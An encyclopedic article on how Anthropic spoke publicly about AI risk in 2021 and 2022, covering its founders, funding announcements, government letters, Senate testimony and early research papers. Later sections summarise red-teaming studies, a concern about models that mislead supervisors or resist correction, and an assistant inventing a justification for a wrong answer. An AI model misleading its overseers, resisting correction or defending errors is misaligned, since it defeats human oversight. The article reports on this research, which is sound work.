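# Anthropic's low public profile on AI risk in 2021 and 2022

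## The company, its founders and three kinds of quiet

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, based in San Francisco, that makes the Claude family of models. Seven people who had worked together at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, founded it at the beginning of 2021. It has since become one of the most valuable companies in the world. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after an offering that valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

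Anthropic now tells prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). A prospectus has to list risks, so this disclosure was not entirely voluntary. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic said very little in public about such risks. It published research papers, gave few interviews and trained a chatbot that it did not release during that period.

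### Leaving OpenAI

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. OpenAI (2020) wrote that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project, which would probably do less product development and more research. It did not name the project or the colleagues. Anthropic began about four weeks after the group left, according to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*.

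The founders were:

- Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who trained in biophysics and worked at Baidu and Google before he joined OpenAI in 2016. There he ran the safety team and a team that studied how AI models improve as they grow.
- Daniela Amodei, his sister and the company's president. She had been a congressional staffer and had worked at the payments company Stripe, and at OpenAI she became vice president of safety and policy.
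- Jared Kaplan, a physicist and professor at Johns Hopkins University who had been a research consultant to OpenAI.
- Chris Olah, who spent three years at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and moved to OpenAI in 2018. His field is interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside an AI model.
- Tom Brown, an engineer. He was among OpenAI's first 20 employees and later led its research engineering, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*.
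- Sam McCandlish, who also came from OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief architect.
- Jack Clark, who joined OpenAI in 2016 and later ran policy at Anthropic. He had been a technology journalist, which is worth remembering when the subject is how the company dealt with the press.

Some lists add an eighth name, Ben Mann. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the company's share filing leaves him out of the group of founders who control its votes, though the company says it is still fair to call him a co-founder. Seven more OpenAI staff followed soon afterwards, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME.

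The founders' account of why they left OpenAI has grown blunter. In December 2020 Dario Amodei thanked his colleagues and said he was proud of the work. Fifteen months later, he and his sister described a "focused research bet" in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). They wanted to train large models and do safety research on those same models, in an organisation that made all its decisions with that bet in mind. OpenAI was larger and had other work to do. In 2024 Amodei told Perrigo that he and his co-founders had trusted one another, and declined to comment when asked if he had distrusted others at OpenAI. One person who had spoken with him in 2020 said that Amodei distrusted Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president.

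Amodei told the technology newsletter Big Technology (2025) that a company's leaders have to be honest people with sincere motives, or those who work for them are "just contributing to something bad". Some people at OpenAI had taken the opposite view of the dispute, seeing Amodei's concern for safety as a way to control the company. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that AI should benefit everyone, not only those who say it is too risky for anyone else to build.

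These versions don't contradict each other much, and people who leave a job are usually polite about it at first. According to the 2025 account, Amodei led the training of OpenAI's models but did not control when the company released them or how it presented itself publicly, and his group disagreed with the leadership about both. So the founders had already spent a good deal of time arguing about publicity and release before they started their own company. Clark remembered that they spent half their working time trying to persuade other people.

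### What they had worked on

When Anthropic introduced itself, it listed the team's earlier research, including GPT-3, scaling laws, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and learning from human feedback.

GPT-3 is a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. It can continue a passage from its opening words, and with further training it can answer questions and follow instructions. Engineers run text through a neural network, in effect a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training procedure keeps changing the numbers to improve the predictions, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The finished numbers mean almost nothing to a human reader, which is why Olah's field exists. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 and called it the most powerful language model to date. Today it would be called a frontier model for its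 time, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability then available. Amodei led the project with 50 to 60 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, Big Technology reported, and GPT-3 was a hundred times the scale of its predecessor, GPT-2.

Scaling laws gave the founders reason to think such a jump would be worthwhile. These laws describe how performance improves by predictable amounts as models get larger and are trained with more data and computing power. Amodei first saw these smooth trends at Baidu, in work on speech recognition, and he and his colleagues later studied them in language models.

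Amodei gave a simplified explanation to the Future of Life Institute. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word. In his example, the loss falls by 0.1 each time the model doubles in size. But particular skills can arrive abruptly. He said a model with five billion parameters always fails to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion gets the sum right 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The larger model is a little more than four doublings up from the smaller one, so on his round figures its loss would be about 0.4 lower, and nobody could tell from that drop alone that it had learned to add. Amodei thought this was a useful small-scale analogy for a larger worry, that something might change very fast as models approach human ability, but he said he didn't know if it was the right one.

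The group had also worked on safety, including alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. A model trained to predict text is not necessarily useful or truthful, because its training rewards plausible continuations and the internet contains a lot of plausible text that is false or worthless. One remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose which of two answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Amodei helped pioneer the method, and OpenAI used it on GPT-2. At Anthropic, the founders described the goal of alignment as systems that are "helpful, honest and harmless".

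In the founders' plan, capabilities research and safety research depend on each other. Daniela Amodei pictured capabilities research as a central pillar with safety research winding around it. She argued that some problems only appear once models reach a certain size. A small model that doesn't know an answer tends to ramble, while a larger one may give a false answer so fluently that a user has to rephrase the question several times to catch it. If that is right, a safety company needs large models, and Anthropic had to build the kind of system it worried about. Critics told Perrigo that building such systems adds to a dangerous competition, whatever the safety research achieves.

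### The risk they had in mind

Catastrophic risk here means the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which AI threatens humanity's survival or its whole future.

Amodei went through the usual argument about AI risk in the 2022 interview. Developers keep making more powerful systems, which at some point become more capable than people at everything and may also act with a lot of independence. If developers have not got the systems' aims right by then, the systems could do something terrible that nobody can stop. Amodei found the argument "at least potentially legitimate" and called it part of the motivation for Anthropic's work. In the same answer he questioned "how much value there is in talking about that a lot today". He preferred to study faults in existing models that resemble those people might fear in later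 models.

That is a very direct statement of both the belief and the reticence, but it dates from a year after the founding. Amodei's December 2020 farewell to OpenAI's staff, which OpenAI published, partly shows what the founders thought before then. He said that those leaving and those staying shared "the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence to benefit humanity". Artificial general intelligence means a system with roughly the range of abilities a person has. He added that everyone in the field had to work together "to make sure things go well", but did not say what would happen if they went badly.

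The farewell alone shows only a concern with safety, but the rest of the record strengthens the case that the founders were worried about AI's dangers before they left. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei co-wrote in 2016 while at Google, describes ways machine-learning systems can misbehave, and he was already worried then about the technology's capacity for harm. Clark told Big Technology that Amodei looked at GPT-3 and assumed the approach would keep working until it produced something as smart as a person, at which point "you can't help but be concerned". Perrigo also wrote that Amodei had worried for years about catastrophe from badly handled AI. These last two accounts are recollections, and people do revise their past opinions in hindsight. But they agree with each other and with the 2016 paper, and it would be odd if the founders had started worrying only after they left.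 Since they had thought about the danger a great deal, their silence about it needs an explanation.

Several of Anthropic's early employees and funders had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. Its members were among the first to take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. A spokesperson told Perrigo that neither of the Amodeis had ever identified as an effective altruist, though both were sympathetic to some of the movement's ideas.

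The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a legal form that matched their concerns. Directors of this kind of for-profit company may legally weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its founding certificate. In the 2021 certificate, that benefit was to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions have "the long term benefit of humanity" instead, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who looked at copies of the Delaware filings. Neither wording mentions a danger or a duty to warn the public of one. The legal form gives directors room to put safety ahead of profit, and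 some protection if shareholders sue them for it, but leaves them to decide how much to say in public.

### Three kinds of quiet

"Low profile" runs together several things that a company can do separately.

Quiet about the company means few interviews, little press and a chief executive with no public persona. It began before the company had a name. When OpenAI posted its notice, someone linked to it on a forum whose readers follow AI risk closely, under the title *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, and asked, "Anyone know what the new project is?" Part of the reason for the quiet may have been that the founders hadn't chosen a name yet. Their early list included Sponge, Sloth and Sparrow Systems, and "Anthropic" had the advantage that its web address was free in early 2021.

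Being quiet about risk means not arguing in public that advanced AI could be catastrophic. For instance, when Anthropic announced its first funding round in May 2021, it talked about "reliable" and "steerable" systems and did not mention catastrophe (Anthropic, 2021).

Quiet about capabilities means not releasing, demonstrating or publishing what the company's strongest models can do. The best-known example is the first Claude, which Anthropic finished training in the summer of 2022 and kept for internal testing. More routinely, the company's early plan was to publish what it learned while holding back the core technical details of its models. Some of Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI had already found him too keen on secrecy about what the technology might do.

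One kind of quiet can exist without the others. In an interview of about two hours with the Future of Life Institute, the Amodeis talked freely about the company, and they discussed existential risk once the host asked. A developer could also warn regularly of catastrophe while keeping its best model private, or sell that model widely without ever mentioning catastrophe.

An explanation for one kind of quiet may not explain another. In its first months Anthropic had 15 to 20 employees, and a group that size might well give few interviews. Its size does much less to explain why it didn't release a finished chatbot a year or so later. Fear of setting off a race could explain that decision, but it doesn't obviously explain the wording of a funding announcement.

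There are three main explanations for Anthropic's low profile. The first is that the founders deliberately held back because they thought publicity and product launches would feed race dynamics, the pressure on developers to move faster and take less care because rivals may get ahead. The second is that staying quiet suited fundraising, since a sober research company was easier to present to investors than one that spoke of disaster. The third is that Anthropic was quiet as young companies usually are, with few staff, no product to sell and little to announce yet. More than one of these explanations could be true, even for a single instance of silence.

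## What Anthropic said in public in 2021 and 2022

Anthropic worked for about four months before announcing itself. It registered in California on 3 February 2021, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Its first public statement on record came on 28 May, when it announced its first funding round. That day Daniela Amodei tweeted about "what we've been working on this year", a post cited in the company's entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The table lists the main statements from then until the end of 2022, excluding research papers.

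| Date | Statement | Audience | Nearest it came to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2021 | First funding announcement | Press, investors, possible recruits | "increasing the safety of AI systems" |
| 30 September 2021 | Letter on a national AI computing resource | White House science office, National Science Foundation | "potential harms and societal consequences" |
| 4 March 2022 | Podcast interview with Dario and Daniela Amodei | Listeners of the Future of Life Institute | Existential risk, once the host asked |
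| 29 April 2022 | Second funding announcement | Press, investors, possible recruits | "safety issues at scale" |
| 29 June 2022 | Second letter on the computing resource | The same two agencies | "potential societal impacts" |
| 29 September 2022 | Jack Clark's testimony | A US Senate committee | "well-documented risks and biases" |

The list is certainly incomplete, because web searches miss deleted pages, podcasts without transcripts and most of social media. If a statement isn't on the list, that is only weak evidence that nobody at Anthropic made it.

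Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic*, compiled by outsiders, offers a rough check. It has six entries for 2021 and 2022, two of them for the same event, and more than 25 for 2023. Its compilers missed both letters and the testimony, and they put the Amodeis' departure from OpenAI in 2019, a year too early. Any start-up's timeline also gets more entries once it has a product. Still, the difference is large enough that a few missing entries wouldn't change it much.

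### The two funding announcements

Anthropic titled its first announcement "Anthropic raises $124 million to build more reliable, general AI systems". The text is a few short paragraphs long. Counting the headline, "reliable" occurs three times, and "steerable" and "interpretable" twice each. The announcement doesn't mention catastrophe or extinction. The word "risk" occurs once, in the name of an investor, the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

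A reliable system does what its makers expect, and a steerable one follows direction. Like interpretability, these properties matter at every level of danger. "Unreliable" can describe both a chatbot that invents a quotation and a superhuman system that nobody can stop. Someone who already worried about unstoppable AI could find that concern in Anthropic's vocabulary, while someone who had never heard of it would probably think of software bugs.

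The announcement was a little more specific about safety research. Anthropic planned to make large models more reliable, develop tools for interpreting them, and build human feedback more tightly into how it developed and deployed them. The announcement did not explain what might happen if this research failed.

Dario Amodei said in his statement that the company would first make the research advances needed for "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy those systems in a way that benefits people. He added that he and his colleagues "expect to concentrate on research in the immediate term". Investors and reporters could take this to mean that no product was coming soon, but it was a forecast with no end date, and he did not promise to stay out of the market. He also did not hide what the company meant to build, since the headline includes the word "general" and the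 text mentions large-scale systems twice.

Anthropic referred anyone who wanted to know more to its website and job advertisements. In one advertisement, which AI Business quoted, the company told applicants that its staff worked as a single team on "just a few large-scale research efforts" towards "steerable, trustworthy AI". The advertisement was aimed at people who preferred large projects to small puzzles. Anthropic also said it would treat AI as an empirical science and that it was important to evaluate the technology's possible effects on society.

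Anthropic had some results to describe by its second announcement, which Timelines Wiki dates to 29 April 2022. In it, Anthropic dropped the word "reliable", used the phrase "steerable, robust, and interpretable", and wrote more about safety as a technical problem. It wanted to build better safeguards into large models during training, so that they would need less correction afterwards. It also wanted tools for looking inside the models, to be confident "that the safeguards actually work".

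Amodei came closest to a warning when he said the company would examine "the unpredictable ways in which capabilities and safety issues can emerge at-scale". If developers can't predict what a larger model will be able to do, they may not know that it is dangerous until they have built it. This is one premise of the usual argument for catastrophic risk, but Amodei left out the rest of the argument. The word "risk" again appears only in the name of the same investor.

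The wording of the second announcement was closer to the founders' actual concerns. Daniela Amodei also talked about having the "culture and governance" to develop safe systems as the company grew. But someone who read only these two texts would not learn that some of the people involved thought AI might threaten humanity.

### What the press made of it

At least three outlets covered the launch on the day. In the Financial Times, Waters and Kruppa (2021) reported on the funding and the split from OpenAI in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*. Two people "familiar with the split" said it followed disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, according to a sentence from the story quoted in Matuschak (2023), *Anthropic AI*. In its headline, TechCrunch called Anthropic "the new AI research outfit from OpenAI's Dario Amodei"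 and said it had "$124M to burn". Kelsey Piper covered the launch for Vox's Future Perfect newsletter. The EA Forum lists all three pieces.

AI Business also focused on the split in its article of 2 June. Its reporter found eleven former OpenAI employees at the new company and only one publicly listed employee who had worked elsewhere. The article called OpenAI "something of a Microsoft vassal" and ended with a sceptical account of public benefit corporations. In Delaware, such a company must tell its stockholders every other year that it is working for the public benefit, but nobody audits the claim.

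Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* is more useful on risk, because its writer tried to explain what "safety" meant, and did so in terms of bias. When researchers asked GPT-3 to complete a sentence containing the word "Muslims", more than 60 per cent of the results involved violent language. Such biases are hard to find in a large model, let alone trace to their causes, and the writer thought this was "likely why" the Amodeis wanted systems that people could interpret and steer.

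That was a sensible guess from what Anthropic had published, and bias was a real problem with GPT-3. But it shows how a reader from outside the field could take Anthropic's word "safety" to mean whichever AI harm they already knew about. The launch coverage doesn't show whether Anthropic intended this. The same writer complained mildly that there weren't many details yet about how the company would carry out its plans.

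It is unclear whether any founder gave a proper interview at launch. AI Business took its quotations from the announcement and the job advertisement. Tech Brew quoted Daniela Amodei as saying that the team was "focused on pushing forward our research for the next few months" and hoped to have more to share later in the year. That statement isn't in the announcement. She may have been answering a reporter's question, or Anthropic may have sent the same sentence to every outlet.

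### Letters to the White House

Anthropic's longest public statements outside its research were about government computers. In 2021, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Science Foundation asked for advice on a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for academics. Anthropic's response, dated 30 September, is one of 84 to the White House office's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021).

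Anthropic argued that universities were falling behind because modern AI research needs so much computing power. It had several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train models, per researcher, while academic labs sometimes had several researchers per GPU. It proposed that the government buy time from commercial cloud companies and try out the Department of Energy's supercomputers. An ideal national resource might have 100,000 top-end GPUs, which would let academics build models as large as industry's and so replicate and criticise what companies had made.

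The agencies had also asked how the resource could encourage ethical research, citing racial and gender equity, fairness and civil rights as examples. Anthropic suggested that researchers write about the wider effects of their work and pointed to a Stanford review board that considers possible harms before a project receives funding. It also wanted the government to help develop tests for robustness, fairness and bias, but the letter does not discuss catastrophe.

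This omission reveals little, because the White House had asked about computing infrastructure, and its question on ethics steered people towards discrimination. Still, it was possible at the time to raise catastrophe with a federal agency. Two weeks earlier, UC Berkeley's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2021), a letter to the government's standards agency, had listed "global catastrophes" as one of three broad categories of risk, though that agency had asked about AI risk. A search found no Anthropic letter to the standards agency, which proves little.

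Anthropic wrote to the White House again on 29 June 2022, after the project's task force published its interim findings. The letter is in the responses to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022). Anthropic wanted a bolder plan with a 100,000-GPU cluster, which it estimated would cost roughly $4 billion for three years. It suggested that about 30 per cent of the resource's capacity could go to projects that built models on an industrial scale, and that these projects should face a stricter review that considered their effects on society. It also wanted the government to pay for more testbeds, meaning shared facilities and data for testing AI systems.

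Although its founders worried about catastrophe, Anthropic wanted the government to help more people train very large models, and its only stated precautions were review and testing. The proposal has a good safety case, because outside experts can't check systems they have no means to study. But it would also spread the ability to build such systems, and Anthropic did not discuss that danger.

Another respondent, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit in Oxford, told the task force that its recommendations did "not sufficiently address the potential risks" of systems built with the public computers. It worried about misuse by criminals, autocratic governments and people who spread misinformation, and proposed closer scrutiny of larger grants of computing power. Its warning did not extend to extinction, but it was franker than Anthropic's letter, which answered the same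 request.

### Clark's testimony to the Senate

Jack Clark had the most prominent platform of anyone at Anthropic in these two years. He was one of six witnesses before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on 29 September 2022. The committee's official record, *Securing U.S. Leadership in Emerging Compute Technologies* (2024), shows that the senators mainly wanted to discuss competition with China and how to use money from the CHIPS and Science Act, a new law supporting chip manufacturing and research.

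Clark (2022), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, provided what he had been asked for. He recommended more money for measuring progress in AI, more computing power for academics, and more testbeds. He warned that China was roughly level with the United States. His main example was that the Chinese company Huawei described the first public replication of GPT-3 less than a year after OpenAI's paper.

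He discussed the dangers of AI, but neither his written testimony nor his opening statement warned of catastrophe. He wrote that existing AI systems had risks and biases that were hard to identify, so companies might deploy systems that behaved in harmful or unfair ways. He cited a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI for the risks and a business magazine article for the biases. He proposed testing systems before and after deployment, and compared this to the safety standards that give people confidence in cars, food and drugs. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that he had argued for testbeds as a way to catch unintended harms to society.

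Clark came closest to the larger problem when he discussed governance. If the government built a large public computer, someone would have to decide which experiments could use a lot of it and how to test the resulting systems. He thought these were "extraordinarily valuable things to work on in public", whereas most companies worked on them in private. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was arguing for more openness about how to control powerful AI, though he didn't mention how powerful he expected it to become.

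As a demonstration, he had an Anthropic model write the conclusion of his testimony, though he added some specific language and changed a couple of words. He disclosed this in a footnote and told the senators in person that an AI had written his last few sentences. This was two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The specialist podcasts

The frankest public statement was the Amodeis' March 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risks. Dario Amodei discussed those risks and described scaling as "a big part of the path to" artificial general intelligence, in a passage that Matuschak transcribed. That term does not appear in either funding announcement.

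Other staff appeared on similar programmes. Chris Olah talked about interpretability in August 2021 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. These interviews made the founders' beliefs public, but the people most likely to listen were already interested in the dangers of AI. A newspaper reader or a senator would have had to search for the interviews.

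### How quiet Anthropic was

Anthropic said little about itself but wasn't secretive. It named its leaders, gave its approximate headcount and told federal officials about its computing cluster, including the engineers who kept it running. But it mostly lacked a public face. No newspaper profile of Dario Amodei from these two years has turned up, and his only known long interview was with a specialist podcast.

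The company was much quieter about risk. In its announcements, its letters and Clark's prepared testimony, it never argued that AI could be catastrophic. Both announcements and both letters introduced Anthropic as an "AI safety and research company", which at least implies that AI poses some danger, but Clark told the Senate it was an "AI research company". Anthropic left the public to work out what the danger was, though this was not concealment.

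Anthropic's low profile on capabilities is harder to judge, because a company can only withhold a model once it has one. Anthropic was open about its ambitions but far less so about its results. It told the White House in a 2022 letter that most of its $700 million was for "world class infrastructure for running large-scale AI training jobs", but the letter's examples of large models and what it took to train them came from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Outside the research papers, the conclusion to Clark's testimony is the only known public sample of what an Anthropic model could do.

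## How the research papers spoke about risk

Anthropic's researchers wrote more frankly about danger in their papers than the company did in its announcements and letters. A paper typically has a few sentences about more powerful AI at the beginning or end, and the rest is about models that already existed. Eight papers from December 2021 to December 2022 show how frank those sentences were.

### The first alignment paper

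Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) began the introduction to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* by calling current AI models hard to understand, predict and control. They wrote that these problems could already do significant harm, and "might produce truly devastating results" if future systems were more powerful and more widely used, and interacted with the world in unforeseeable ways. The paper lists six of Anthropic's seven founders as authors and thanks the seventh, Daniela Amodei, in its acknowledgements.

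The experiments were much more modest. The team trained a series of language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the largest a little under a third of the size of GPT-3. They gave each model a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations in which an AI assistant behaves well. A model trained to continue text tends to carry on in the same character. To test this, the team wrote pairs of answers and checked whether a model favoured the more helpful, honest or harmless one. The prompt raised the scores, and larger models gained more from it. On other tests, the prompt barely lowered the largest models' scores, but small models did worse, presumably because the prompt disrupted their answers.

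The team also compared two ways of teaching a model: giving it good answers to copy, and showing it which of two answers is better. The second method did much better when answers vary in quality along a scale, as summaries do, but little better when they are simply right or wrong. This was encouraging for RLHF, which relies on a model that predicts people's preferences.

Some of the researchers who worry most about alignment think that extremely capable AI will pose a different kind of problem from today's models. Askell and colleagues wrote that they shared this concern, but that it was best to start with models people could already test. They thought that if they and others kept failing, this would be a persuasive argument for "more cautious norms around scaling up and deploying models".

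In an appendix to "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment", Anthropic's researchers considered adding a fourth word, "handleable", to "helpful, honest and harmless". It would describe an assistant that always responds to correction, which is close to what the field calls corrigibility. They also wanted safeguards to limit the damage an AI can do if its makers fail to align it fully. Readers who knew the literature would recognise the fear of a capable system that has the wrong aims and resists correction, while other readers probably saw these proposals as sensible engineering.

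The papers openly discussed how Anthropic's own work could go wrong. Governments or companies could use good alignment methods to build systems for censorship or oppression, and developers might treat progress on alignment as an excuse for carelessness. The papers' comparisons of training methods might also help people improve AI capabilities "without regard for safety". This was an awkward admission because Anthropic's policy was not to publish capabilities research.

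### Smooth averages and sudden skills

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) wrote *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* for policymakers and funders as well as researchers. All seven founders co-wrote it, and Clark was the corresponding author. Of the eight papers, it has the most complete argument about where AI development was heading.

The argument starts from scaling laws. A model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls along a power law as developers use more computing power:

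L = a × C^(−b)

L is the loss, C is the computing power spent on training, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to earlier results. Each doubling of computing power cuts the loss by the same percentage. If b were 0.05, a doubling would cut it by about 3.4 per cent and a thousandfold increase by about 29 per cent. The law holds only if model size and training data grow together, because a shortage of either limits the gains.

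But the loss is an average over many kinds of text, and any one skill affects only a tiny part of it. If one prediction in 10,000 depends on addition, and the loss on those predictions drops from 5 to nearly 0 when a model learns to add, the average falls by about 0.0005, which is too little to notice on the curve. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average.

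They gave three examples, the first a measured version of the one that Dario Amodei gave the Future of Life Institute in round figures:

- GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model managed 8 per cent, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 per cent.
- On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and language understanding, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, when guessing would give 25. The full model, with 280 billion, scored 60.
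- In a series of Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent when the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

All three examples came from other companies' models and involved harmless skills. The worry was that dangerous skills could appear just as abruptly, without showing up in any smaller model the developer had tested. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, abrupt jumps happened in a minority of tasks but were "not especially rare".

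Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised a good objection to the examples in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), where they argued that much of the suddenness comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose a sum has a three-digit answer and, for simplicity, that a model gets each digit right independently. If its accuracy per digit rises from 20 to 43 to 93 per cent, its accuracy on whole answers rises from 0.8 to 8 to 80 per cent. The model's skill improves fairly steadily, but a test that gives no credit for partly right answers makes the improvement look sudden.

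This weakens the claim that something strange happens inside the model. It is less reassuring about safety, because a developer would have to know which skill to measure, and how, before the skill became useful to anyone. A skill that nobody has thought of would still come as a surprise, even if it had been improving smoothly unnoticed.

Ganguli and colleagues studied that kind of ignorance using one of Anthropic's own models. They asked it to predict whether defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, using records of more than 7,000 people whom COMPAS, a commercial program, had already scored. They agreed with critics that nobody should use a language model for this, and chose the task because the harm was so obvious. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS.

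The model was also biased. When the prompt included race, its rate of wrongly predicting that a defendant would reoffend was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, though COMPAS made more of these errors overall. Nobody had trained the model for criminal justice. Its accuracy rose with size, and its bias grew smoothly above about 12 billion parameters, so this example better illustrates an unnoticed ability than a sudden one.

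Ganguli and colleagues also argued that developers had economic reasons to build large models. Scaling laws let a company estimate what it will get for its money, which makes large models a safer investment than most research. Large models also bring prestige to the institutions that build them. By the paper's count, organisations in five countries had announced nine language models on the scale of GPT-3 since GPT-3. Developers could predict enough to justify building the next model but too little to know what it would do. "Put bluntly", the paper concluded, the next few years would bring more developers building ever-larger models, with strong reasons to deploy them "despite their potential for (possibly unpredictable) harmful societal impact".

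This comes close to describing race dynamics, and it was a good forecast. But the harms Ganguli and colleagues discussed were bias, toxic language, disinformation and falsehoods. They left out the last step of the founders' argument, in which a system becomes too capable for anyone to stop.

When Anthropic wrote to the White House that June, it wanted the government to give academics more computing power but avoided the question of whether this would add risk. The researchers also wanted governments to do this, but they conceded in a footnote that giving more people access could increase risk. They thought the increase would be small because the number of companies was already growing and academics had less reason to deploy models commercially. One can disagree with that reasoning, but the letter could easily have included it.

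One of their recommendations was to find out why abrupt jumps happen, which they thought might be "especially important for future AI safety issues". They suggested looking for the cause inside models, which was the aim of Anthropic's interpretability work.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) is an early example. An induction head is a small component of a language model that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat", the head makes "sat on the mat" more likely. Anthropic's researchers argued that these heads do much more than copy, and that they play a major part in how large models learn from the text in front of them without further training.

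Later work supports much of this. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled the induction heads in three small models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance. The one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way to learn. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically how the heads form in a simplified model, and found that the training time needed for them to form grows with the square of the length of the text. This research is a long way from predicting a dangerous skill, but it shows why the founders thought they could study future danger by examining the inner workings of present models.

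### Training an assistant, then attacking it

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the training that the first paper had laid the groundwork for. Paid workers talked to models of up to 52 billion parameters and chose between pairs of answers. Some asked for help and picked the better answer, while others tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one so that the model could learn what to avoid. The team retrained the assistant on new conversations about once a week.

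Many people expected this kind of training to make models less capable, and it did for those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. Larger models, however, improved on most standard tests when given no worked examples. Workers also preferred the assistant's answers to professional writers' answers about 57 per cent of the time, though the team warned readers not to rely on that figure. The assistant was far from reliable. It told one researcher that five is greater than seven, and when the researcher objected, it invented a distinction to defend the answer.

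Bai and colleagues had "a general concern" that their training made models aligned only "on the surface". Their evidence was about bias. The trained models were more positive about every racial and religious group, but their gender biases closely tracked those of the models they started from.

They also noticed a deeper problem, which was that human feedback stops penalising a model's errors once they are too subtle for people to spot. One of their examples was a fluent answer about the origin of the word "gaol". This weakness would matter far more in a system that understood its work better than the people rating it, and they said they took very seriously whether their methods would keep working as AI improved. They thought that only a community of expert researchers who shared their data could deal with "potential safety failures from advanced AI systems". They also mentioned "more speculative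 failure modes" without listing any. These may well have included the catastrophes the founders feared, but an outsider had no way to tell.

Anthropic published its study of the attacks, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, in September 2022. It covers models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters in four versions: a plain model, one with a prompt asking it to behave well, one that writes several answers and keeps the least harmful, and one with RLHF. Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. The researchers released all 38,961 attacks for others to study, and hoped this openness would help the field agree on standards for such tests. The harms they found ranged from offensive language to subtler, non-violent unethical advice. The abstract does not mention any danger from future systems.

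### Supervising a model that knows more than its user

Anthropic's researchers became more specific in November. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, asked how people could supervise AI that is better than they are at the task. They wanted methods that would still get trustworthy information out of models that know things their supervisors do not, or that "are acting intentionally to mislead us". All seven founders are among this paper's authors too.

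Superhuman AI is hard to experiment on because none exists, so the team borrowed a design called sandwiching from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It needs a model that knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then check how they did. The aim is to find methods that people could trust on the first attempt, when no expert can check the results.

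Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, using tests with known answers in place of experts. Participants could question a 52-billion-parameter assistant as much as they liked. On MMLU, they got 57 per cent right alone and 75 per cent with the assistant, while the assistant's own best score was 66 per cent. In the second test, they had five minutes to answer a question about a story of some 5,000 words. They scored 49 per cent alone and 77 per cent with help, and the assistant scored 67 per cent. Frontier models have since passed 90 per cent on MMLU, the figure the team used as an estimate of human expert performance, so repeating the experiment today would require much harder questions.

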